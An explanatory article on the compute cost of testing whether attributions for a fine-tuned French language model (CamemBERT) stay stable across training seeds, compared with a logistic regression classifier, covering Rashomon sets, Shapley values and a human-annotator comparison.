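# The computing cost of testing whether language model explanations are stable, compared with small linear models

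## What is a stability test, and which computations does it require?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an e-mail. Developers usually train it by having an algorithm adjust the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until its labels match those that people gave to a set of examples. Explanation methods are meant to show which parts of an input led to the label. Because training involves random choices, these explanations can change when someone trains the same classifier again on the same data, even if its accuracy does not. A stability test measures how much they change. It requires many trained classifiers, while ordinary use requires only one. Each additional classifier takes seconds of computing for a small linear model, and anything from minutes to years of processor time for a language model.

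### One task and two classifiers

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) built two classifiers that label press articles as news or opinion. They used 10,000 French-language articles from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, half news and half opinion. Of these, 8,000 were for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test.

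The simpler classifier is a linear model called logistic regression. It describes an article by nineteen numbers, including measures of its adjectives, negation words and average word length. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a sum s, and converts s into a probability of "opinion" with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Only twenty numbers are learned in training: the nineteen weights and the constant.

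The other classifier is CamemBERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. It reads the text itself as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). Its developers pretrained it by having it fill in hidden words across 138 gigabytes of French text, which gave it a general command of the language. Bogaert and colleagues then fine-tuned it to tell newspaper genres apart by attaching a small output layer and training the model further, in two passes through the 8,000 labelled articles.

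Fine-tuning uses random numbers to set the output layer's initial weights, order the articles, and choose the tenth of the units that dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, switches off at each step. A pseudo-random number generator produces these numbers, and a single number, the seed, determines all of them. Fine-tuning with two different seeds therefore produces two copies of the model with the same design and training data but different weights.

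An attribution explains one prediction by scoring how much each word or feature contributed to it. In the linear model, these scores take almost no computation, since each is the feature's weight times its value. For CamemBERT, Bogaert and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards through the layers until each token has a share of it.

### The procedure

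The test begins with M fine-tunings that differ only in the seed, followed by a measurement of each copy's accuracy. The next step is to keep the equivalent models, meaning copies whose accuracies do not differ by a statistically significant amount. Bogaert and colleagues take the best accuracy in a group, a, and the worst, b, and compute

z = |a − b| / √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the mean of a and b, and n is the number of test articles. They count the group as equivalent if z stays below 1.96. With 1,000 test articles and accuracies near 95%, that permits a gap of about 1.35 percentage points. (The textbook formula for two independent samples has 2/n where theirs has 1/n, and would permit about 1.9 points.) A larger test set makes smaller differences detectable, so fewer copies pass.

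Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, used a looser rule and kept every model within 5% accuracy of the best one. All 200 copies that Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned would pass that rule, since their accuracies ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, but they selected only 100 with their significance test. A looser margin requires less computing but weakens the claim that the models are interchangeable, because an owner has a reason to prefer a model that gets three more articles in a hundred right.

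Either rule draws a sample from something larger, the Rashomon set: all models of a given kind whose loss (the error that training minimises) lies within a chosen margin ε of the best one's. For a linear model the set has a simple shape. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, show that in linear regression with a penalty on large weights it is an ellipsoid around the best weights. If the features are independent, the weight of feature k can lie anywhere within

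√( ε / (v + α) )

of its best value, where v is the mean square of the feature and α the strength of the penalty. Take v = 1, a negligible penalty and ε = 0.01. Any weight smaller in size than 0.1 can then change sign, and its attribution changes sign with it. So the Rashomon set of a linear model can hold contradictory explanations too. Training just ends at the same point of the set every time.

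Nobody can list every model in a language model's Rashomon set, and retraining with new seeds reaches only part of it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a rough idea of how small that part may be. On a sentiment task, 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs had unstable rankings across five fine-tuning seeds, compared with 88% across ten models made by adding random noise to all the weights. The paper treats the noisy models as equivalent to the full Rashomon set, which is valid only if they perform about as well as the original, and it presents the fine-tuning result as preliminary. Still, a test that varies only the seed probably understates how much equally good models can disagree.

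Equivalent models sometimes give the same article different labels. If one model labels it "news" and another "opinion", their explanations should differ because their decisions do, so that difference shouldn't count as instability. The test therefore uses only concordant inputs, which are texts that all the equivalent models label the same way. Adding a model to the group can remove texts from this set but cannot add any.

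The next step is to compute one attribution for each of the m equivalent copies on each of T concordant texts. The explanation method should add no randomness of its own. Some popular methods estimate their scores by random sampling, so they can return different scores for the same model and input (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert avoid this problem by using a deterministic method in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026). Brunet and colleagues used sampling but reused the same samples for every model.

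For a text of n words, the tester now has m lists of n scores. Loncour and colleagues correlate each list with the average of all the others and take the mean of the m correlations. A value of 1 means that all copies explain the text alike; random explanations would give values around 0. They tried this on an artificial task with a known answer, in which every sentence had ten words and the two classes differed only in a first name, John or James. Across 100 copies, all with perfect accuracy, stability was close to 1 and the name received the high scores. When they replaced James with a random word, so that only the absence of John marked the second class, stability in that class dropped to about 0.7.

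The near-perfect score is a useful control because it suggests that the explanation method does not cause disagreement by itself, at least when one word determines the label. Real articles are harder. For those, Bogaert and colleagues leave open the possibility that scores for single tokens may be too simple to represent what the model computes, which would itself make explanations vary.

### The cost formula

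Adding up the work gives

total = P + M(F + V) + m·T·E

P is the compute needed for pretraining, F for one fine-tuning, V for one accuracy check and E for one explanation. P appears once because all the copies start from the same pretrained model, and an auditor who downloads that model does not have to repeat the pretraining. F and V are multiplied by M rather than m because copies that fail the equivalence test take as much compute as those that pass. If half of them fail, each usable copy requires the compute of two fine-tunings and two checks. Searching for concordant texts adds no compute if they come from the test set, since the accuracy check has already produced a label from every copy. The final comparison takes little enough compute to leave out, since even comparing 100 copies pair by pair requires only 4,950 comparisons of short lists per text.

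Most of this computation is unnecessary for the linear model. It has no pretraining, so P is zero apart from the one-off work of counting features such as adjectives in each article. Bogaert and colleagues found that their logistic regression converges to a unique solution, so changing the seed produces the same model, and M and m both fall to 1. This holds if the algorithm runs until it converges and no feature duplicates another. The remaining computation is F + V + T·E, and every term is tiny. Because the seed doesn't change the model, a linear model passes a seed-based test by construction. To measure how fragile its explanations are, an auditor has to vary something else, such as the sample of training articles, or explore the Rashomon set directly.

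### Units and a worked example

Computing work has three common measures. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a job's FLOP count does not depend on the machine that runs it. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour, and is the usual basis for prices. Wall-clock time is how long someone waits for the job to finish. The copies in a stability test do not depend on each other, so ten processors can fine-tune them in about a tenth of the time one would need, using the same number of GPU-hours.

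*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a rule of thumb for language models. A forward pass, which turns an input into an output, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. Parameters frozen during training need only about 4, because their adjustments don't have to be computed.

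The rule leaves out the part of the work that grows with the length of the text, but it is accurate enough for budgeting. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

We can apply it to the news-or-opinion classifier, which has 110 million parameters and reads about 500 tokens per article. Two passes through 8,000 articles make 8 million training tokens. We assume 200 copies of the classifier, of which 100 are equivalent, 500 concordant texts, and one forward and one backward pass per explanation.

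| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning (F) | 6 × 110 million × 8 million tokens | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| One accuracy check (V) | 2 × 110 million × 500,000 tokens | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| One explanation (E) | 6 × 110 million × 500 tokens | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |
| All fine-tunings and checks, M(F + V) | 200 × (F + V) | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| All explanations, m·T·E | 100 × 500 × E | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

To convert FLOP into hours, we need the processor's peak speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that speed it actually reaches. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, according to *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs. It may be lower in small jobs. At 30% utilisation, a processor with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about three minutes for one fine-tuning and about ten hours for the whole test.

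Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of those ten hours, but only because the assumed explanation method needs so little compute. Müller and colleagues used 300 samples per explanation for two of their methods. If each sample takes a forward pass, the compute in the last row of the table grows a hundredfold and exceeds that of fine-tuning. Once the linear model has its nineteen features, a prediction takes about 40 FLOP, compared with 10¹¹ for CamemBERT.

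The example also leaves out P. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies the 6-FLOP rule to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Pretraining that model took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, almost 70,000 times as many as the entire stability test calculated above.

### Why examine copies that nobody deploys?

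The publisher labels articles with only one model, so it is fair to ask why explanations from the other 199 copies should matter. An attribution that correctly describes what the deployed model computed stays correct whatever another model would have computed. On this view, variation between copies may even be a good sign. Brunet and colleagues grant that faithful explanations should differ when the underlying functions differ. Two models can also reach the same answer through different computations.

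The reply is that only the seed singled out the deployed model from its equivalents, and the seed also determined its explanation. The developer may have tried several seeds and kept the most accurate copy, but the test data don't support preferring it to equivalent copies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about attributions in general, that even a faithful one depends on which model training happened to produce. Bogaert and colleagues give the example of a defendant who receives an automated judgment with a reason, when equally accurate copies would have reached the same verdict for reasons that look quite different to a human reader. Presenting only one of those reasons would be at least partly arbitrary.

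Brunet and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on each of three credit and insurance datasets, varying only the seed. For a given applicant, swapping one model for another changed the three leading reasons, or the direction of one of them, with a probability between 36% and 72%, depending on the dataset and the type of explanation. The probability that one of those reasons switched between counting for and against the applicant was much lower, between 0.2% and 8%. They did not restrict the comparison to applicants whom all the models treated alike. Most of the instability was therefore in which reasons ranked in the top three, which is less alarming than a reversal but still awkward for a lender who has to state its main reasons.

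Both sides are right about different questions. "Which words led this model to call this article opinion?" is about the deployed model, so one faithful explanation answers it, using computation E and no retrained copies. "Does training on these articles produce classifiers that rely on quotation marks?" is about the training procedure, and a single model is only one sample of what that procedure produces. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a trained model, which it calls an artifact, from the procedure that produced it, and warns that most published results on pretrained language models rest on a small number of artifacts.

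Some questions of the second kind sound like the first. For example, a rejected loan applicant who asks what to change wants advice that will still hold when she reapplies, but the lender may have retrained its model by then. Brunet and colleagues conclude that explanations given to such people may be of little use or even harmful without some guarantee of how long the model will stay in use.

Bogaert and colleagues varied the fine-tuning seed but used a single pretrained CamemBERT, so their findings hold for that CamemBERT and could differ for one pretrained from a different seed. Sellam and colleagues note that the effect of the pretraining seed can't be estimated from a single pretrained model. An auditor who wants to include that effect has to move P inside the bracket, which changes the formula to M(P + F + V) + m·T·E.

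## What did a direct comparison of a linear model and a language model measure?

The FLOP estimate for the news-or-opinion classifier depends on an assumed processor speed. Bogaert and colleagues also published measured times for both of their classifiers, taken on a server with an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor. We can use these times to work out how many hours the whole stability test takes. The linear model doesn't need the test because its explanations never change with the seed, but their results also show how many more mistakes it makes.

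### The measured times

| Step | Logistic regression | CamemBERT, one copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15 minutes | 13 days* | – |
| Training | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes | 960 |
| Labelling the test articles | 1.3 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 7 |
| Explaining the labels | 4 seconds | 4 minutes | 60 |

The eight minutes are two passes through the training articles at four minutes each. According to the caption, all the times are estimates for the 1,000 test articles, which fits labelling and explaining, but training used 8,000 articles. If four minutes covered only 1,000 of them, 200 fine-tunings would take almost nine days. The labelling time suggests that four minutes covers all 8,000. Labelling 1,000 articles takes 9.6 seconds, and training takes about three times as much computation per article, so a pass through 8,000 should take 8 × 3 × 9.6 seconds, or just under four minutes.

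Bogaert and colleagues list 15 minutes of pretraining for the linear model but do not explain what that time covers. It is most likely the time taken to count the nineteen features. Processing the whole corpus of 5.3 million tokens in 15 minutes would require a speed of about 5,900 tokens per second, which is plausible for software that recognises adjectives and verbs. If the 15 minutes covered only the test articles, the whole corpus would take two and a half hours.

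The 13 days given for CamemBERT cannot be the time on a single processor. The figure has an asterisk but no matching note, both here and in the French original, *Sensibilité des explications à l’aléa des grands modèles de langage* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024). *CamemBERT* (Martin, Muller and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the model, reports that pretraining took a day on 256 NVIDIA V100 processors. *Data-Efficient French Language Modeling with CamemBERTa* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2023) converts this to roughly 28 days on six A40s, server processors closely related to the A6000. Finishing in 13 days would require about thirteen A40s.

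### From one copy to 200

Suppose an auditor downloads the pretrained model and wants explanations for all 1,000 test articles from each of 100 equivalent copies. Fine-tuning 200 copies takes 200 × 8 minutes, or 26.7 hours. Labelling the test articles with all 200 copies adds half an hour, and explaining the labels with 100 of them adds 6.7 hours, for a total of about 34 GPU-hours. The linear model needs to be fitted once and to label and explain the articles once, which takes 5.8 seconds plus the 15 minutes of preparation.

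Bogaert and colleagues used less computing than this on explanations, because they compared the copies on only two texts and ran the full test set through only ten copies. But their table leaves out the search for good settings before the 200 runs, when they tried a range of learning rates, batch sizes from 1 to 64, and one to four passes through the data, all with seed 0.

Without the preparation, the language model's test takes about 21,000 times as long as the linear model's. Part of this comes from slower steps: fine-tuning, checking and explaining one copy of CamemBERT takes 12 minutes, about 126 times the linear model's 5.8 seconds. The need for 200 copies multiplies that by another 167. (The second factor is below 200 because half of the copies never reach the explanation step.)

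It is fair to include the time spent counting the linear model's features but not CamemBERT's pretraining, because an auditor has to count the features but can download the pretrained model. On that basis, one linear model takes about 15 minutes in all and one copy of CamemBERT takes 12, so the linear model saves time only when the auditor trains more than one. The auditor counts the features once, and 200 linear fits on resampled articles, with explanations from 100 of them, would add about 13 minutes.

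The FLOP estimate was ten hours, with the same number of copies but half as many texts to explain. It fell short of the 34 hours mainly because fine-tuning ran at about 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, roughly a third of the assumed speed. Explanations, which make up a fifth of the 34 hours, were also slower than estimated. One forward and one backward pass per text should take about three times as long as labelling, but layer-wise relevance propagation took 25 times as long. Explaining 1,000 articles therefore took as long as a training pass through 8,000.

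Still, 34 hours is about a day and a half on one workstation processor. The test is slow but practical for a model of CamemBERT's size, provided that nobody has to repeat the pretraining. Pretraining took about 4,000 GPU-hours by Antoun and colleagues' conversion, some 120 times as many hours as the whole test.

### What the linear model gives up

The linear model labels 88.9% of the test articles correctly, which means 111 mistakes per 1,000 articles. The worst of the 200 CamemBERT copies makes 69, and the best makes 34. Even the gap between the linear model and the worst copy is far above the limit for equivalence (z is about 4.6, and the limit is 1.96). An auditor who switches to logistic regression to save computation is therefore testing a different and less accurate classifier.

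The gap between the two classifiers widened when Bogaert and colleagues tested them, without further training, on 1,000 articles from *Le Soir*, a Belgian daily newspaper. The linear model fell to 76.8%, while the best CamemBERT copy reached 90.5%. Features such as the share of long words probably depend on a newspaper's house style, and *Le Soir*'s articles are longer than the broadcaster's.

CamemBERT also did better in other comparisons on the same kind of task. *Detecting opinion in news* reports 89% for a model with 18 features and 97% for CamemBERT. Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon (2024) trained both kinds of model on 8,000 Belgian articles and tested them on 1,000 Canadian ones, and CamemBERT did better than a model with 32 features. Escouflaire, Venant and colleagues (2024), in *La subjectivité dans le journalisme québécois et belge*, used 80,000 articles from eight Belgian and Canadian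 media and found that CamemBERT transfers better between them. These studies come from overlapping groups of researchers and concern one task in one language, so we can't tell from them how large the gap is in general.

Bogaert and colleagues conclude only that simpler models may be interesting alternatives where explainability and computing cost matter. Whether losing seven points of accuracy is acceptable depends on the use. A newspaper archive could probably accept the loss, but a court or a lender would have to weigh the extra wrong decisions against the benefit of stable explanations.

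### How far the explanations differ

Bogaert and colleagues measured disagreement among the copies by taking two short news texts of 49 and 51 tokens and explaining each with 100 equivalent copies. They split the 100 explanations into two halves, joined each half into one list of scores, and correlated the two lists. They repeated this for 10,000 different splits. The correlation, which would be 1 for identical explanations, was about 0.15 for the first text and 0.4 for the second, with fairly wide margins of error.

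Choosing the copies more strictly made little difference. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.34 among the 50 copies with the closest accuracies, and 0.18 and 0.47 among the 50 most accurate. This suggests that an auditor can't get stable explanations just by using more compute to train extra copies and keeping the best.

The examples suggest that the low correlation reflects differences a reader would notice, not just small random ones. For one news article about a parliamentary motion, the copies with seeds 1 and 2 gave high scores to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the copy with seed 3 favoured nouns for political actors, such as "government" and "European Union". All three labelled the article correctly. A reader who saw only the first explanation would think that the classifier responds to the structure of the text, while one who saw only the third would think that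 it responds to the subject.

The linear model relied mostly on quotation marks and verbs for the same article. Bogaert and colleagues scored words by dividing each feature's weight among the words that count towards it. For example, in an article with ten adjectives, each adjective gets a tenth of the adjective weight. If a feature's weight points towards the other label, its words get zero for that feature.

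The word scores omit average word length and a measure of varied vocabulary, because these features describe the article as a whole and can't be divided among single words. The linear model's explanation is therefore repeatable but incomplete. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the scores are at least as faithful as those for CamemBERT, which is plausible but untested. A complete explanation would be easy to give as a list of nineteen weighted features, but it couldn't be shown by highlighting words.

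### A linear model with borrowed features

Bogaert and colleagues also tried to narrow the accuracy gap by using CamemBERT's explanations to find new features for the linear model. They took ten equivalent copies of CamemBERT, explained all 1,000 test articles with each, and averaged the scores of each token that occurred at least ten times. They kept the tokens that ranked in the top hundred for at least five copies, and read the fifty strongest for each class.

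The news list contained days of the week, verbs of quotation such as "specifies", and words that point to a source, such as "according to". The opinion list had verbs of thought, judgemental words like "disaster", and discourse markers like "in short". Some entries, such as "parking", looked like accidents of the dataset. From these patterns the researchers defined nine new features and added them to the original nineteen.

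| Model | Accuracy on RTBF articles | Accuracy on *Le Soir* articles |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 19 features | 88.9% | 76.8% |
| Linear, 28 features | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| Best CamemBERT copy | 96.6% | 90.5% |

The gain on the RTBF articles is too small to be statistically significant. It is also not an independent test, because the researchers found the new features by looking at explanations of the same test articles. The *Le Soir* result is more convincing because the researchers did not use those articles to find the features, and the gain of 3.8 points is significant. That gain closes a little over a quarter of the gap to the best CamemBERT copy.

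Bogaert and colleagues used only ten of the 100 copies to explain the test set, to keep the computing time reasonable. This took 40 minutes, whereas using all 100 would have taken 6.7 hours. The saving of about six hours is small compared with the 27 hours that the fine-tuning had already taken. At their measured speeds, fine-tuning and explaining ten copies takes two GPU-hours, if all ten are equivalent.

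The enriched model keeps the original's main advantage, which is that training it with a new seed changes nothing. But its features now depend on which ten copies the researchers explained. Ten others might have produced a different list of words, and so different features and explanations. The rule that a token must rank highly in at least half of the copies somewhat reduces this risk. The researchers could check directly by repeating the search with another ten copies and comparing the resulting features, which would take another 40 minutes to generate explanations, plus their reading time.

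### Are scores for single words too simple?

The correlations may measure a fault in the explanations and not in the classifier. CamemBERT can use word order, grammar and links between distant words. There may be many ways to reduce all of that to one number per word, and small differences between copies of the model could then produce large differences in the scores. To check this, Bogaert and colleagues propose testing whether a simpler language model, such as one with fewer parameters, is less sensitive to the seed.

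Bogaert and Standaert (2024), in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, statistically defined the signal and noise in a set of explanations, which are roughly what the explanations have in common and how they vary. Using one score per word and simple averages, they found more signal in the explanations of feature-based models than in those of CamemBERT. This would be expected if word scores suit a linear model but not CamemBERT, and also if the copies of CamemBERT really rely on different things, so the result does not distinguish between the two.

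In later experiments with the same explanation method, Loncour and colleagues shuffled the words of their John-or-James sentences. The near-perfect stability dropped slightly, although the name still revealed the answer. The researchers also compared the press articles with an English-language task, sorting abstracts of scientific papers into astrophysics and number theory. Copies reached 99.8% accuracy on the abstracts, and their explanations were more stable than those for the press articles.

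Loncour and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary of the two sciences differs more clearly, so the copies have less freedom in what to rely on. They note that the easier task and the length and language of the texts might also play a part. However, in an earlier thesis, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) compared the press articles with film reviews and concluded that the stability of explanations does not follow the difficulty of the task. Clear marker words therefore seem the better guess. They also fit the objection well, because word scores are stable where single words determine the decision and less stable where it depends on how words combine.

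If so, the remedy would be richer explanations, which would take much more computing. A text of 500 tokens needs 500 scores if each token is scored separately, but almost 125,000 if each pair of tokens is scored. Richer explanations might agree better across copies of the model, but Loncour and colleagues leave this open, and an auditor would still need to train the copies to find out.

### Do human readers disagree as much?

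People who agree that an article is opinion may also point to different words as the reason. If they vary as much as the copies do, the variation might reflect the task more than any defect of language models, because many words in an article can reveal its genre. Bogaert and colleagues suggested an experiment with human readers in their first study, and Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) carried it out in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*.

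The researchers recruited 42 native French speakers, including 26 journalism students. The students labelled 60 short excerpts as news or opinion and highlighted the words that led to their choice, using three colours for three degrees of importance. All 26 agreed on the label for only 16 of the excerpts. The researchers picked ten of these at random, five from each class, and gave them to the other 16 readers. They then fine-tuned 100 copies of CamemBERT, each with a different seed, and explained each copy's label for the same ten excerpts.

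At the speeds of the first study, the computing would take about 13 hours, nearly all of it for fine-tuning. The readers produced about 1,700 annotations over more than two months, so the language model probably took less time than the readers in this experiment.

The researchers measured agreement by correlating each explanation with the average of the others, as Loncour and colleagues did. People agreed with one another more than the copies did when the researchers counted only the most important word in each explanation, but less when they counted all the words. People were slightly more consistent than the copies on opinion texts and slightly less consistent on news. The researchers conclude that the models' explanations are not systematically more variable than human ones.

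With all words counted, the copies scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on average for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. These scores are correlations with an average explanation, whereas the first study's 0.15 and 0.4 are correlations between pairs of explanations, so the figures are not directly comparable. Averaging many explanations cancels out much of what is peculiar to each, so single explanations correlate better with the average than with one another. If every pair correlates at r, the correlation between one explanation and the average of many others is close to √r. The first study's two news texts would then score about 0.4 and 0.6. The text at 0.6 is in line with the later results for news, and the one at 0.4 looks unusually unstable. With only two texts, the first study could not have shown how typical either was.

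Part of the difference between people and copies comes from the form of their explanations. Readers marked a few long passages and left the rest blank, while relevance propagation gives every token its own score. When the researchers sorted the copies' scores into the same four levels the readers used, the patterns of agreement became more similar. They warn that coarser scores can by themselves raise such correlations, even if the reasoning is no more similar.

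Readers and copies also relied on different words. In a news excerpt about a financial regulator, readers marked the regulator's name, the word "study" and the date, while the copies put more weight on quotation marks and the verb "comments". So the copies don't vary in the same way as readers, even where they vary by a similar amount.

The result for the single most important word probably matters most to an auditor, because a lender or a court usually states the main reasons and not a score for every word. On that word, the copies agreed with each other less often than people did. Their disagreement is also harder to explain, because the copies were trained on the same articles and differ only in a random number, while two readers may know different things about journalism and can be asked about it.

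The copies also disagreed on the label for one excerpt from an opinion article. All 42 readers called it opinion, but 57 of the 100 copies labeled it news. Such a text is not concordant, so the correlations in a stability test cannot measure this kind of instability.

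## Why are linear models cheap to fit, to explain and to vary?

In the comparison by Bogaert and colleagues, logistic regression trained in half a second and gave the same explanations whatever the seed. Both results follow from the mathematics of linear models, which also gives a formula for how far the explanations of equally good linear models can differ. An auditor can use the formula to calculate this spread, which is often wide, without training more models.

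### Fitting

A linear model needs about d multiplications and d additions to make a prediction from d features. Training also requires comparing the prediction with the correct label and calculating how to change each weight, which roughly doubles the work. One pass through n examples therefore takes about 4nd FLOP. For 8,000 articles and nineteen features, that is about 600,000 FLOP, and a hundred passes would take 6 × 10⁷. One fine-tuning of CamemBERT takes an estimated 5.3 × 10¹⁵, almost 90 million times as much. The measured times differ by a factor of only 960, probably because most of the linear model's time is overhead, such as starting the software.

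The seed makes no difference because a linear model fitted with the usual regularization has only one best set of weights. The loss for both linear and logistic regression is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill therefore can't get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest. A convex loss can still have a flat floor, where many different sets of weights share the lowest loss. The usual regularization removes the flat floor by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to a positive number λ times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty curves upwards in every direction, so if two different sets of weights shared the lowest total, their average would have a lower total still, which is impossible.

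Every seed therefore gives the same weights, as long as the training data and λ stay fixed. Language models have no such guarantee because their loss is not convex, so different seeds can lead to minima where the models compute different things.

### Explaining one prediction

A common way to explain a linear model's score is to ask why it differs from the score of an average input. The attribution of feature j is then its weight times its distance from its average:

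φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

Suppose a small model classifies text as news or opinion. Its score is based on three counts per hundred words, plus a constant of −1, and higher scores mean "opinion".

| Feature | Weight | Average article | This article | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.4 | 6 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Quotation marks | −0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Negations | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

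The average article scores 0.1 and this one scores 3.4. The three attributions add up to the difference, 3.3. Quotation marks count towards "opinion" here because the article has fewer of them than usual. Computing the attributions took three subtractions and three multiplications, without running the model again.

Most other models must be run many times to explain a prediction. A popular method is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among the players who earned it. The calculation starts with none of the input's features known and reveals them one at a time. Each feature gets the change in the expected score when it is revealed. That change can depend on which features are already known, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

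In the example, revealing the adjectives first moves the expected score from 0.1 to 1.7. Revealing them last, after negations and quotation marks, moves it from 1.8 to 3.4. The change is 1.6 in all six orders because a linear model adds its terms. The average is therefore also 1.6, and the simple formula gives the exact Shapley value. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for linear regression with independent features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used explanation method SHAP, includes the formula as a special case and credits it to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

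The computation this formula saves grows quickly with the number of features. Nineteen features have 524,288 subsets, and a general method may have to evaluate the model on each of them. Even without the formula, explaining a linear model would take little computation. At 40 FLOP per prediction, evaluating the model once on every subset takes about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP, far less than the 3.3 × 10¹¹ estimated for one explanation of CamemBERT.

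The formula explains the score, not the probability that logistic regression computes from it. If unrevealed features stay at their averages, revealing the adjectives first raises the probability of "opinion" from 52% to 85%. Revealing them last raises it by only 11 percentage points, because the probability is already high. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives different Shapley values for the same model depending on whether they explain the log-odds (the score s), the probability or the final decision. An auditor should therefore choose one of these three before comparing explanations.

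### When features move together

Revealing one feature can also change what we expect of another. For example, articles with many adjectives may tend to have few quotation marks. The simple formula leaves out such links, but conditional Shapley values account for them by updating the expected values of the hidden features after every reveal.

Suppose a model's score is just its first feature, so the second has a weight of zero. Both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 for the input in question. If the second feature is considered first, the expected score rises from 0 to 0.9, because a high value of the second feature makes a high value of the first likely. Averaged over the two orders, the first feature gets 0.55 and the second gets 0.45, although the model never uses the second. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature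 attributions* (2022) gives a similar example and notes that spreading credit like this can feel unnatural.

The simple formula describes what the model does with its inputs, while the conditional version describes what each input reveals about the score, so the better choice depends on the question. The conditional version also takes more computation, even for a linear model, because it needs an expected value for every combination of features. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) proposes approximations to reduce this work. The simple formula seems the more natural choice for checking whether a model's own reasoning is stable, and it has the advantage that some rival methods give the same results. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) shows that SHAP and another method, expected gradients, give identical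 attributions for linear models when both use the whole dataset as the basis for comparison.

### The range of every weight

Brunet and colleagues' formula for how far a weight can move within the Rashomon set applies when the features are independent. For ridge regression (linear regression with the squared penalty), an exact formula also covers correlated features.

Let X be the table of training data, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, and let w* be the best weights. The loss is the sum of squared errors plus the penalty. It is a quadratic function, and its slope at w* is zero, so moving from w* to any other weights w raises the loss by exactly

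(w − w*)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(w − w*)

The matrix XᵀX measures how strongly each feature varies and how strongly pairs of features vary together, and λI adds λ to each diagonal entry. The Rashomon set contains all weights for which this expression is at most ε, and it forms an ellipsoid centred on w*. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this and gives a formula for the set's volume.

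The range of each weight follows directly. If B is the inverse of XᵀX + λI, weight j can lie anywhere within

√(ε · Bⱼⱼ)

of its best value. Laberge and colleagues derive a similar formula for any weighted sum of the weights. It covers attributions, because an attribution is a weight times a fixed number. It also covers the difference between two weights, which shows whether two features can swap places in a ranking.

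For example, suppose a linear model is fit to 100 training examples with two features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best weights are 0.4 and 0.2, λ is negligible, and ε is 1 in total, or 0.01 per example.

| Quantity | Best value | Range if uncorrelated | Range if correlation is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.4 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.63 |
| Second weight | 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.43 |
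| First minus second | 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.34 | −0.25 to 0.65 |
| Sum of both | 0.6 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

When the two features are uncorrelated, every good model gives both a positive weight and gives the first a larger one. When their correlation is 0.9, some good models give the second feature the larger weight, and a few give it a negative weight. But the sum of the two weights varies less than it does without correlation. The data determine the features' combined effect well but constrain only weakly how it is divided between them.

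A stronger penalty narrows the ranges. With λ = 10, each weight in the correlated case can move by 0.17 instead of 0.23, although the best weights would also shift. This stability comes from the developer's choice of λ, not from the data.

The main computation is inverting one matrix with as many rows as there are features. For nineteen features, this takes a few thousand multiplications, and the result can be reused for every input. The formula gives the true extremes, whereas any finite sample of retrained models underestimates the spread, as *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) points out.

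The formula is exact only for squared errors. For logistic regression, an ellipsoid approximates the Rashomon set well when ε is small. Because the loss is convex, standard optimisation software can also find the largest and smallest values of any weight directly. This takes two optimisations per weight, which is still quick with nineteen features.

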